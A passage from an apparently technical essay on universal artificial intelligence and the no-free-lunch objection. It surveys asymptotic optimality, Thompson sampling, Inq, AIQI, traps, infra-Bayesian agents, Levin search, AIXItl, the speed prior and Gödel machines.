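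His framework starts with a vocabulary, which is a set of facts that a learner can express. A statement is any set of these facts that can all be true together. Its completions are the statements that contain it, including itself. A statement's weakness is the number of its completions, and a statement is simpler when it lists fewer facts.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "alive", "has wings" and the names of ten kinds of bird. The statement "sparrow" has four completions, because we can add "alive", "has wings", both or neither. The statement "alive, has wings" has eleven, because we can add any one of the ten birds or nothing. So "alive, has wings" is weaker than "sparrow", even though "sparrow" is simpler.

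A task consists of inputs, which are incomplete descriptions of a situation, and correct outputs, which complete those descriptions. A policy is a statement that restricts which outputs the learner may give, and it is correct if it allows exactly the correct outputs. A learner sees a small task and looks for a policy that is also correct for a larger task containing it. If the only example so far is that "alive, has wings, sparrow" is acceptable, the policies "sparrow" and "alive, has wings" both fit. Bennett would choose the second, because he thinks explanations should be no more specific than necessary.

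He cites his earlier proofs that choosing the weakest policy is necessary and sufficient for learning from as few examples as possible, and that choosing the simplest policy is neither. In his experiments, weak policies generalised 110 to 500 per cent better than simple ones. He also argues that if the vocabulary contained every possible fact, any combination of facts would itself be a single fact, so all policies would be equally simple. He thinks simplicity seems to work because natural selection and other goal-directed processes favour vocabularies in which weak statements are short.

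The theorem assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett justifies this by saying that the environment is impartial between goals. But this assumption is step 2 of the no-free-lunch argument, and the definitions in his paper seem to lead to the usual tie. Suppose the larger task adds living, winged birds of the other nine kinds. There are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely ways to decide which of them are acceptable. "Alive, has wings" is correct only if all nine are acceptable and "sparrow" only if none are, so each is correct in one case out of 512.

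The same is true for any set of inputs, because a policy allows one particular set of outputs and so is correct for just one of the equally likely tasks with those inputs. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), which uses the same framework, also requires the allowed outputs to match the correct ones exactly. Weak policies gain an advantage if we count a policy as successful whenever it allows all the correct outputs, even if it also allows wrong ones. "Alive, has wings" then succeeds in all 512 cases and "sparrow" still in only one. But this count leaves out half of the possible mistakes. A theorem in favour of weakness has to rely on a lenient count like this or on a distribution that isn't uniform. Better experimental results don't settle the question, because a method can do well on particular tasks and still perform the same as other methods across all of them.

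Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, much as complexity depends on the machine. If we add names for a hundred patterns of plumage that only sparrows have, "sparrow" has 404 completions and "alive, has wings" has 211, so "sparrow" is now the weaker statement, although neither the birds nor the example has changed. Bennett answers that an objective vocabulary would contain every fact. No finite learner could have that vocabulary, so in practice it has a smaller one, set by its designer or by evolution.

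## Guarantees that do not rest on an average

A guarantee that holds separately in every environment of a class doesn't require weighting the environments, so it doesn't depend on a reference machine or a vocabulary. Researchers have proved such guarantees for several agents. Most of them establish only that the agent will eventually do as well as it still can. If it has fallen into a trap by then, its best possible performance may be poor.

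### Three versions of asymptotic optimality

Suppose an agent with policy π has reached step t in the true environment. Let V* be the best value that any policy could still obtain from there, and Vπ the value that the agent's own policy will obtain. Both count rewards from step t onwards and divide by the discount weight that remains, so they don't shrink just because the agent gets older. Call the difference V* − Vπ the gap at step t. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a strong and a weak version of asymptotic optimality, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved results about a version "in mean". In every environment of the class,

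- *strong* optimality requires the gap to shrink to zero with probability 1;
- *weak* optimality requires the average gap over all steps so far to shrink to zero with probability 1;
- optimality *in mean* requires the expected gap at step t to shrink to zero as t grows.

Suppose an agent chooses at each step between two slot machines, one that always pays 1 and one that never pays. If it pulls the bad machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, so it is weakly optimal. But the gap is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps, so the agent is not optimal in either of the other senses. Another agent pulls the bad machine with probability 1/t at step t. It also makes infinitely many bad pulls, yet it is strongly optimal, because Vπ averages over the agent's own random choices and the chance of a bad pull shrinks to zero.

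The averaging theorems don't conflict with such guarantees. If a fair coin decides every reward in an infinite table of action sequences, all policies have the same average reward. The table is computable with probability zero, because there are only countably many programs. An agent can therefore succeed in every computable deterministic environment without raising its average over all tables. The guarantee also places no limit on how badly the agent does in its first million steps.

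### What Lattimore and Hutter ruled out

The absolute no-free-lunch theorems, which construct, for each learner, a problem on which it does badly, restrict these guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter proved three limits for deterministic policies in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

No such policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Suppose pressing "up" gives a reward of 0.5, pressing "down" gives 0, and γ is 0.99. The next 29 steps then carry about a quarter of the remaining discount weight, so pressing "down" 29 times in a row would create a gap of about 0.125. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop doing this. Let T be a step after which it never does so again. A second environment is identical until the agent presses "down" 29 times in a row after T, and from then on "down" gives a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this and gets at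 most 0.5, while always pressing "down" is worth about 0.75.

No computable policy is even weakly optimal. The proof resembles Putnam's. The environment computes what the policy would do, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. Lattimore and Hutter don't think this should worry us much, because the bad environment is about as complex as the policy and the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial. They concede that if the environment is itself a learning agent, the two could each grow more and more complex in response to the other.

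No policy, computable or not, can achieve weak optimality if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). An agent with this discount function is farsighted, since at step t it puts half of its remaining weight on the next t steps. Some environments release a large reward only after an equally long run of apparently useless actions. To check for these, the agent would have to spend a fixed fraction of its life exploring, which is too much even for weak optimality.

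Lattimore and Hutter found an incomputable policy that is weakly optimal under geometric discounting. It keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At each step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. The bursts get longer, so they can eventually test any plan that matters within the agent's horizon, but they take up a shrinking share of its time. With natural logarithms, they occupy about a hundred of the first million steps.

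BayesExp, a later agent, explores whenever it expects to learn enough, and it is weakly optimal in random environments too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* modifies it to obtain a weakly optimal policy that is limit computable, provided the horizon grows slowly enough.

### Thompson sampling

AIXI has no guarantee of this kind because it can stop exploring too soon. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 at first and may switch to 1 at some unknown step. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the switch never happening and spreads the rest over the possible switching steps, with less on later ones.

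With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should try the uncertain button at the start, when the chance that it already pays is 1/4. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.456, which is less than the 0.5 the agent can get for certain. The agent will therefore not press the button again, even if the button starts to pay one step later.

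Thompson sampling keeps a Bayesian agent's beliefs but changes how it acts on them. The version that Leike and colleagues studied repeats three steps:

1. Draw an environment at random, using the current posterior weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment for one *effective horizon*, which is long enough to contain all but a small share of the remaining discount weight.
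3. Update the weights on what happened and draw again.

With γ = 0.99 and a share of 1 per cent, the effective horizon is 459 steps. The share shrinks over time, so the agent follows each successive draw for longer.

The true environment's weight never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. An environment that wrongly predicts more reward also keeps its weight until the agent draws it and tests the prediction. The earlier agent never pressed the right-hand button because it was 90 per cent sure of permanent punishment. With Thompson sampling, it would draw the rewarding environment once in ten draws on average, and then press the button. A dogmatic prior can delay this press but can't prevent it. The agent will also press the button if doing so does lead to permanent punishment.

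Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, as long as the prior gives every environment in the class positive weight. It is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent commits to each environment it samples. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step at home, and a two-step corridor leads to a locked door with a larger reward behind it. The agent thinks the door may unlock someday, but in the true environment it never does. Halfway down the corridor, an agent that knew this would turn back, for a value of 0.45 when γ is 0.9. The Thompson sampler continues to the door, for a value of at most 0.405. It makes this trip infinitely often, though less and less frequently.

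The same paper also bounds *regret*, the expected reward the agent loses over its first m steps compared with the best informed policy. Unlike the gap, regret includes losses from the first step onward and does not discount rewards. The average regret per step shrinks to zero if the environment is *recoverable*, the discount weights stay positive and never rise, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. An environment is recoverable if an agent that acts as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the optimal policy has almost as much value ahead of it as one that acted optimally all along, with the difference vanishing as t grows.

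Geometric discounting satisfies these conditions, but it makes recoverability very demanding. If a mistake always takes ten steps to undo, those steps carry about 10 per cent of the remaining weight when γ is 0.99, however old the agent is. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows in proportion to √t, so that share falls to about 5 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step one million.

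Neither theorem specifies how long learning takes, and exploration can lose a lot of reward. In an example from the paper, one slot machine reliably pays slightly less than 1, and exactly one of n others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Suppose n is 1,000 and the reliable machine pays 0.991. With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the reliable machine forever. The Thompson sampler tries about 500 machines that pay nothing, on average, to gain an extra 0.009 per step. Even at one pull each, it would need about 55,000 further steps to make up the loss. The Thompson sampler therefore has a guarantee in every environment but a lower average performance than the Bayes-optimal agent.

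### Exploring for information

The proof against strong optimality covered only deterministic policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that a randomised agent can achieve it. Their agent, Inq, usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Otherwise it follows an *expedition*, a plan for the next m steps that maximises the amount it expects to learn. The amount learned is the relative entropy between its beliefs after and before the expedition.

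At each step, Inq follows a particular m-step expedition with a probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expected information gain. For a three-step expedition, this probability is at most 1/36. Inq also decides again at every step whether to continue, so it must make the same choice three times in a row to complete that expedition. This avoids the Thompson sampler's problem in the corridor, because Inq is never committed to walking the second half.

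Cohen and colleagues make the weights in Inq's prior fall slightly faster than 2^(−K) so that the prior has finite entropy. Inq therefore has only a finite amount to learn in expectation, and its probability of exploring shrinks to zero. This can happen only if Inq would learn little from even the most informative expedition, so its predictions must have become accurate for every plan of fixed length, including plans it rarely follows. The plan that is best according to these predictions then has nearly the best value.

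The theorem covers all computable environments, including random ones. It holds if the true environment belongs to this class and the agent's horizon stays bounded, as it does with geometric discounting. Any prior works if it has finite entropy and gives every environment a positive weight. Inq is incomputable, and no computable agent could have the same guarantee. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon could either.

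### Agents that predict their own behaviour

Inq and AIXI both search through possible plans. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture ξ over environments and a mixture ζ over policies, one of which may be its own. For each action, it estimates the value of taking that action now and then behaving as ζ predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

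This is only one step of optimisation, so a pessimistic forecast can be self-fulfilling. An agent that expects to waste a good opportunity has no reason to seek it. Catt and colleagues announced a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and shares its maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence. The proof needs extra assumptions about both mixtures. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the policy mixture must also contain Self-AIXI's own policy, which is another grain-of-truth condition.

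Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, consider some of the extra assumptions unjustified. They show that Self-AIXI does not need them if it takes a random action with a small fixed probability, though it then ends up close to optimal rather than exactly optimal.

Kim and Lee devised this proof for an agent of their own, AIQI, which doesn't even model its environment. AIQI predicts only how much reward it will receive. It works as follows:

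1. For each available action, a Bayesian mixture of predictors forecasts the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to one of M levels.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward with probability 1 − τ, and a random action with probability τ.
3. H steps after each action, the actual total is known. The agent uses these totals to update its predictors.

The delay in step 3 complicates learning because the totals for the last few actions are still incomplete. AIQI therefore keeps N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and each mixture learns from only every Nth total.

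Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above 0, some settings of H, M, N and τ eventually keep the gap at or below ε, with probability 1, in every environment of the class. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, for example, their conditions hold if the agent acts at random once in 10,000 steps, looks 917 steps ahead, distinguishes 10,000 levels of reward and keeps 1,307 mixtures. AIQI also comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value from the histories it eventually reaches.

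To see why looking one step ahead is enough, let d be the most the agent can lose by choosing the wrong action now, given that it will follow its own policy afterwards. The full gap at one step is at most d plus γ times the gap at the next. Applying this L times gives

gap ≤ γ^L + d/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, d = 0.0001 and L = 500, the gap is at most about 0.017. The inequality requires d to be small along imagined futures the agent may seldom visit. Random actions make this possible because they keep the probability of every short sequence of actions positive, so the predictions for each sequence improve.

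The result holds for geometric discounting and for weights that decay faster. It also requires a grain of truth in every environment of the class, meaning that AIQI's predictors must include the correct one for its own rewards, which depend on how AIQI behaves. Reflective oracles provide such a class, but they make the agent incomputable. If several AIQI agents satisfy the conditions, each eventually plays a nearly best response to the others.

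Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI is not self-optimising. An AIQI agent that learns from someone else's actions predicts the rewards of that person's policy, not those of a better one. AIXI can work out a better policy from the same data because it has a model of the environment. So two agents with similar guarantees about their own experience can learn very different things from others.

### Two doors

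Suppose the heaven and hell of Hutter's example lie behind two doors in a hall, and nothing in the hall shows which is which.

If the agent must open a door at once, every policy is asymptotically optimal in all three senses. Behind the good door, the agent earns the maximum. Behind the bad door, it earns nothing, but no policy could earn more from there, so the gap is zero. The definitions compare the agent's policy only with what is still possible, so they ignore the reward it lost by choosing that door. Lattimore and Hutter noted in 2011 that an agent could deliberately enter a "hell" and still count as optimal. They thought this problem seemed unavoidable for learning in worlds with traps.

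The guarantee can also make an agent worse off. Suppose the agent can stay in the hall and earn 0.6 per step. If the two arrangements of the doors are equally likely, opening a door earns 0.5 per step on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent stays. But staying forever earns 0.4 per step less than the optimum in both environments, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually open a door. Until it does, it behaves the same way in both environments, so in at least one of them its chance of choosing the bad door is at least one half.

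### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that something similar happens to asymptotically optimal agents in almost any dangerous environment. Their theorem assumes the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent will then either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it.

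The main step is a lemma that the agent must follow every computable plan of fixed length infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If the agent followed such a plan from such a situation only seven times, some computable environment would behave exactly like the true one for those seven attempts but give a reward of 1 forever after the eighth. The agent would never find this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. The same argument works for any other finite number.

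If each attempt at the plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. It can survive forever only if dangerous opportunities stop arising, in which case Cohen and colleagues call it incapacitated. In the real world, an agent that can't find any way to destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too. The outcome is nearly the same for a weakly optimal agent, except that dangerous opportunities may still occur in a vanishing fraction of steps.

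One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the lemma, even in environments that contain a heaven. AIQI's fixed rate of random actions is a simpler hazard. With two actions and τ = 0.0001, it chooses each action at random once every 20,000 steps on average, even if that action is fatal.

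The lemma depends on the size of the class. An agent that could rule out environments where the eighth attempt brings permanent reward would not need to make that attempt. Much work in reinforcement learning goes further and assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state. Cohen and colleagues think this assumption may have misdirected research on safe exploration, because algorithms that rely on it may fail catastrophically where it is false. A guarantee for every environment in a class removes the need to weight problems, but it makes the choice of class matter much more. A single absurd environment is enough to make the agent jump, even if it would have negligible weight in an average.

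Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest guarantee. Their agent, *Mentee*, explores by deferring to a mentor, who chooses the action, and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. If Mentee's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and its horizon is bounded, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers shrinks to zero. The mentor can be far from optimal but must be safe. In a small simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

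### Planning for the worst case

All of these agents need a hypothesis that fully describes the true environment or their rewards. This requirement is hard to meet when the world is more complicated than the agent, such as when it contains other agents of the same power. *Infra-Bayesianism* allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out the theory in online posts from August 2020, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning.

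In the simplest version, a hypothesis H is a set of environments instead of a single one, and it is true if the actual environment is any member of the set. The value of a policy π under H is its value in the worst member:

V(π, H) = minimum of V(π, μ) over all μ in H.

The agent chooses the policy that maximizes this minimum. The sets of distributions are closed and convex, so any probabilistic mixture of two members is also a member. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi called such sets credal sets, and that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences.

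For example, an agent can bet on the next bit of an endless sequence or pass. A correct bet earns a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and passing 0.6. Every second bit is 0, and the bits in between come from a process that no program can compute, so no computable hypothesis gives the true sequence. But the partial hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is true and simple. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all distributions over sequences in which every second bit is 0.

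The agent bets on 0 for the predictable bits and earns 1 on each. It passes on the others and earns 0.6, because either fixed bet earns 0 in the worst case and choosing between them by coin toss earns 0.5 on average. Its average is therefore 0.8 in every world where the hypothesis is true, whether or not that world is computable.

An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true has to learn. Suppose there are ten slot machines and ten hypotheses, each of which specifies a minimum payout per pull for one machine and nothing about the rest. The agent always pulls the machine with the highest minimum among the hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. If the machine pays at least that minimum, the agent earns at least as much as the true hypothesis guarantees. If it pays less, the agent loses at most 1 and discards the hypothesis. The agent never discards the true hypothesis, so its total regret is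 at most 9, however many times it plays and however the machines behave otherwise.

Regret here is measured against the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* points out that this is an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight. In the betting game the target is 0.8, although someone who knew the incomputable bits could earn 1 every time.

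*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies regret in more general problems of this kind. In one of its models, each hypothesis specifies a recommended action for each state and, for that action only, a lower limit on the expected sum of the reward and a score for the next state. Because the limit applies to an average, the agent needs many observations to tell a false hypothesis from bad luck. Ordinary slot-machine problems are a special case in which every set has one member. For those, Leike and colleagues cite a lower limit on worst-case regret that grows like √(KT) for K machines and T pulls, so no algorithm for the more general problem can improve on that rate.

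Traps remain a problem because a single ordinary environment is also a permissible hypothesis. In the hall with two doors, an agent with one hypothesis that contains both arrangements will stay in the hall, because staying guarantees 0.6 and choosing a door by coin toss guarantees an expected value of only 0.5. But if the two arrangements are separate hypotheses, no policy can have low regret under both.

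Kosoy has proved a result about traps in a different setting, where the agent observes the state fully and there are finitely many states. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen a mentor take that action there, so it learns from the mentor what it can't safely find out for itself. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret stays finite.

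Some versions of the infra-Bayesian agent still need a prior. They maximise a weighted average of their hypotheses' worst-case values, so the result depends on the weights. A regret bound that holds under each hypothesis avoids this dependence, but someone still has to choose the hypotheses. If the only hypothesis is the set of all environments, it certainly contains the true one, but it also contains an environment that never gives any reward. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, so all policies tie.

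## Agents with limited time and memory

AIXI and Inq have guarantees that cover all computable environments, but no program can run either of them. Anything people could build is a program with limited time and memory, so the diagonal argument applies to it. For any such agent, some computable environment computes the agent's next action and rewards any other action. The guarantees for AIXI and Inq therefore answer only part of the no-free-lunch objection, because they don't show what a real machine can achieve.

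A more modest aim is an agent that does at least as well as every other agent with the same time and memory. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter suspected that no such agent exists. An agent that combines all the programs running within a time limit will usually exceed that limit itself. Known constructions instead give the agent far more time than its rivals, or compare it only with rivals that come with a proof.

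### Sharing time among all programs

Leonid Levin published the oldest of these constructions in 1973. It solves problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some work, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct.

Levin search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a fraction 1/2^l of the available time. It checks each candidate answer a program outputs and stops at the first correct one. The search can run in phases, with phase i running every program of l bits, for l < i, for 2^(i − l) steps. In phase 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 9-bit program gets two. These allowances double in phase 11.

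If a program of l bits finds and checks an answer in T steps, Levin search takes at most about 2^l × T steps, even if nobody knows which program it is. For a 20-bit program that runs in one second, the upper bound is about 12 days. For a 100-bit program that runs in one second, the factor 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30 and the upper bound is about 4 × 10^22 years, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

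Computer scientists call Levin search optimal up to a constant factor, because the factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the number to be factorised. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, shows how weak this property is. Li and Vitányi had described a cruder method that runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Levin search is itself one of these programs. If it is program 1,000, it gets one step in every 2^1000, so the cruder method is also optimal up to a constant factor.

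Levin search is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. It divides running time among programs according to the weights of the universal prior, so shorter programs get more time. If a target is in one of a million places and nothing distinguishes them, Levin search may need a million attempts or more, so it does no better than blind search. It has an advantage only if a short program can find the target, which means that the target's position has some pattern.

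The factor shrinks if a solver can reuse earlier work. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which spends half its time on programs that begin with its most recent successful program and half on programs built from scratch. If 80 bits of a 100-bit solution are already stored, the search only has to find the other 20, and the factor falls from 10^30 to a few million. Hutter calls the solver the first practical implementation of universal search and reports that it learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. Such savings also count against the argument from finite energy, which assumed that work on one task doesn't help with the next.

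Levin search is of little use to an agent that must act in the world, because such an agent cannot check a policy quickly. As Schmidhuber points out, measuring a policy's lifetime reward takes a whole lifetime, so the agent could test only one.

### Proofs instead of tests

Hutter's 2002 paper replaces the check with a proof. Suppose we have a correct but slow program for some task. His algorithm divides its time among three processes:

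- One process, with 10 per cent of the time, lists all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers as the slow one and runs within a stated time limit.
- Another, also with 10 per cent, calculates what those time limits are for the current input.
- The third, with 80 per cent, runs the program that has the lowest limit so far.

The algorithm takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus the time spent finding the proof and calculating the limit. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and mathematicians know one whose time grows like n^2.81. If there is a provably correct method whose time grows like n² log n, Hutter's algorithm will take at most five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even if no human ever discovers that method.

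Finding the proof can take a very long time. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, Hutter's formula allows more than 10^300 steps. This number doesn't grow with n, so it eventually becomes small compared with the rest of the steps, but only for grids far larger than anyone will ever multiply.

AIXItl applies the same idea to agents. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter considers programs that output two things at each step, an action and an estimate of the reward they will go on to earn. If AIXItl simply followed the highest estimate, it would favour programs that exaggerate. It therefore admits only programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed their true value under the mixture ξ. The procedure is:

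1. Write out every string of a chosen length P, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its value.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. At each step of the agent's life, run all the remaining programs for up to t computing steps each. If a program hasn't answered by then, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

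The first stage takes about P² × 2^P computing steps, and each later action takes about t × 2^l. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, a computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 40 billion years per action. A 100-bit program has room for only about a dozen characters.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits t and l that has a proof of length P or less. But the theorem is about estimates, not the rewards the agent earns. Suppose one program would earn 0.9 but has a provable estimate of 0.4, while another would earn 0.5 and has a provable estimate of 0.5. AIXItl follows the second. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well but take unreasonably long to justify their actions. He doubts that a sophisticated policy can do without any justification, but accepts that the justification may not translate into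 an estimate of this sort.

AIXItl can also follow a different program at every step, which causes trouble if one program starts a plan that the others can't continue. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game midway, though changing players between games is usually harmless.

These agents don't meet the standard of equal resources, since AIXItl uses up to 2^l times as much computing time as each program it competes with. It is also computable, so some environment defeats it. That environment is only slightly more complex than AIXItl's program, which is short because it consists of a fixed procedure and the three numbers t, l and P. The environment is unusual because it is extremely slow. It has to repeat AIXItl's whole calculation before it can calculate a reward.

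### Penalising slow programs

In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives low probability to data that take a long time to compute. A simple version gives a program the weight

2^(−l) / T,

where l is its length in bits and T is the number of steps it takes to produce the data. Doubling the running time then costs as much as adding one bit. Suppose one program has 100 bits and takes 2^80 steps, and another has 150 bits and takes 2^20 steps. The universal prior gives the first about 10^15 times as much weight as the second. The speed prior gives the second 1,024 times as much weight as the first.

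A predictor that uses these weights learns quickly if its data take little computation to produce. The argument that bounded the mistakes of Solomonoff's predictor on a deterministic source also applies here. The bound is l + log₂ T mistakes, where l is the length in bits of the program that generates the data and T is the number of steps it takes. If a 100-bit program takes n² steps to produce n bits, the predictor makes no more than 140 mistakes in the first million bits. If the program takes 2^n steps, the bound is 100 + n, which allows a mistake at every bit.

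Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, were the first to establish how well speed priors predict and how long they take to compute. Their variant of the prior can predict any random source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. They also proved that Schmidhuber's original version predicts every deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time, but left open whether it predicts random sources as well.

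The speed prior is computable, so the diagonal argument must apply to it. A program that reverses the guesses of a polynomial-time predictor also runs in polynomial time, and the predictor gets every bit of that program's output wrong. So no polynomial-time predictor can learn all polynomial-time sequences. The speed prior can learn them because it takes longer to compute than they do. Filan and colleagues proved that no program can compute their version in polynomial time. Their upper bound on the time is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2^(2^n) for a string of n bits, which is a number with 309 digits when n is ten.

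A computable predictor can learn every source in a large class, as long as it has much more computing time than the sources do. This weakens the diagonal argument against real machines, because an adversary has to be at least as powerful as the machine it defeats. Other people and machines can be such adversaries, though much of nature may not be. A speed prior also assumes that processes that need a lot of computation are rare, and if this is wrong, data can only partly correct it. Genewein and colleagues mention the speed prior as a way to make AIXI computable, but say that agents of this kind remain impractical.

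### A machine that rewrites itself

AIXItl searches for proofs by brute force and can never change the way it searches. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can change any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with any method for choosing actions, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm or AIXItl. Alongside this, it searches for proofs using a version of Levin search that tries out programs for writing them. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial program, the resources each computation uses and the possible behaviour of the environment. Another axiom defines a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

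The machine replaces its program only when it proves that switching to the new program now has a higher expected utility than continuing with the present one. It doesn't have to calculate either utility to prove this. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change.

Schmidhuber gives an example of how this can remove a huge constant. The machine starts with AIXItl in a world where pressing a lever always earns a reward, and its axioms include this fact. AIXItl would earn nothing until it had finished checking all its proofs. A short proof shows that it is better to stop checking and press the lever, so the machine rewrites itself to do that.

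Schmidhuber's "global optimality theorem" implies that the machine won't accept a small improvement if waiting for a larger one has higher expected utility. Continuing with the present program includes continuing to search, so its expected utility already takes account of better rewrites that the search might find later. Suppose the first rewrite is worth 10, and waiting for one worth 12 would lose 1 in reward. Waiting is then worth 11, so the statement that making the first rewrite is better than continuing is false, and correct axioms can't prove it.

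The theorem applies only to the rewrites that the machine makes. If the machine never finds a suitable proof, it keeps its initial program, however bad, and the theorem still holds. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, and that in some environments it can never prove the value of any rewrite.

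Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either if there is no proof that a change is useful. This isn't convincing, because people often adopt a change after seeing it work in a few trials. His earlier *success-story algorithm* does something similar. It keeps the changes that have led to faster reward so far and undoes the others. It doesn't guarantee that a change is the best available, but it can improve without a proof.

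The machine's optimality is also relative to its utility function. It can replace that function only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one. A machine that starts with a foolish goal will therefore keep it unless it can prove that adopting another goal would serve the foolish one.

### What the axioms concede

Schmidhuber says the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out universal problem solvers, because they concern only the very special case of problems drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set. Igel and Toussaint showed that the theorems hold for search under a somewhat broader condition, but his point still holds. Like Hutter, Schmidhuber rejects the assumption that all problems count equally.

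But the Gödel machine can't reject that assumption by itself, because its axioms determine what it can prove about its environment. If its axioms make all tables of rewards for sequences of actions equally likely, then all policies have the same expected reward, and the machine can't prove that any way of learning is better than acting at random. If computation also reduces its reward, it can prove that it would gain by deleting its learning algorithm and then its proof search. Schmidhuber mentions a similar case, in which the machine earns the most by repeating one action as fast as possible and may delete most of its software.

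With different axioms, the same Gödel machine might prove that learning is worthwhile. Schmidhuber suggests several options, including the assumption that the environment follows some computable distribution and the stronger assumption that it comes from the speed prior. Hutter's programme requires the same choice of weights. A Gödel machine can become much better at using its initial assumptions, but the proofs that justify each improvement rely on those assumptions. Even this universal machine is therefore subject to the main point of the objection, that a learner needs some bias it can't derive from data or logic.

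The proofs may also be out of reach in practice. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) lists AIXItl and the Gödel machine as simple formal models of agents that are extraordinarily intelligent but physically infeasible. Goertzel thinks intelligence with limited resources depends heavily on different kinds of learning that share intermediate results and help one another out of dead ends. On this view, a practical agent may be structured very differently from an ideal one.

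### Wang's definition

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Insufficient resources* means that the system has a fixed amount of memory and processing power, while new tasks can arrive at any time and may have deadlines. *Insufficient knowledge* means that the system's knowledge may not determine the answer to a task, and that new evidence can overturn any of its beliefs.

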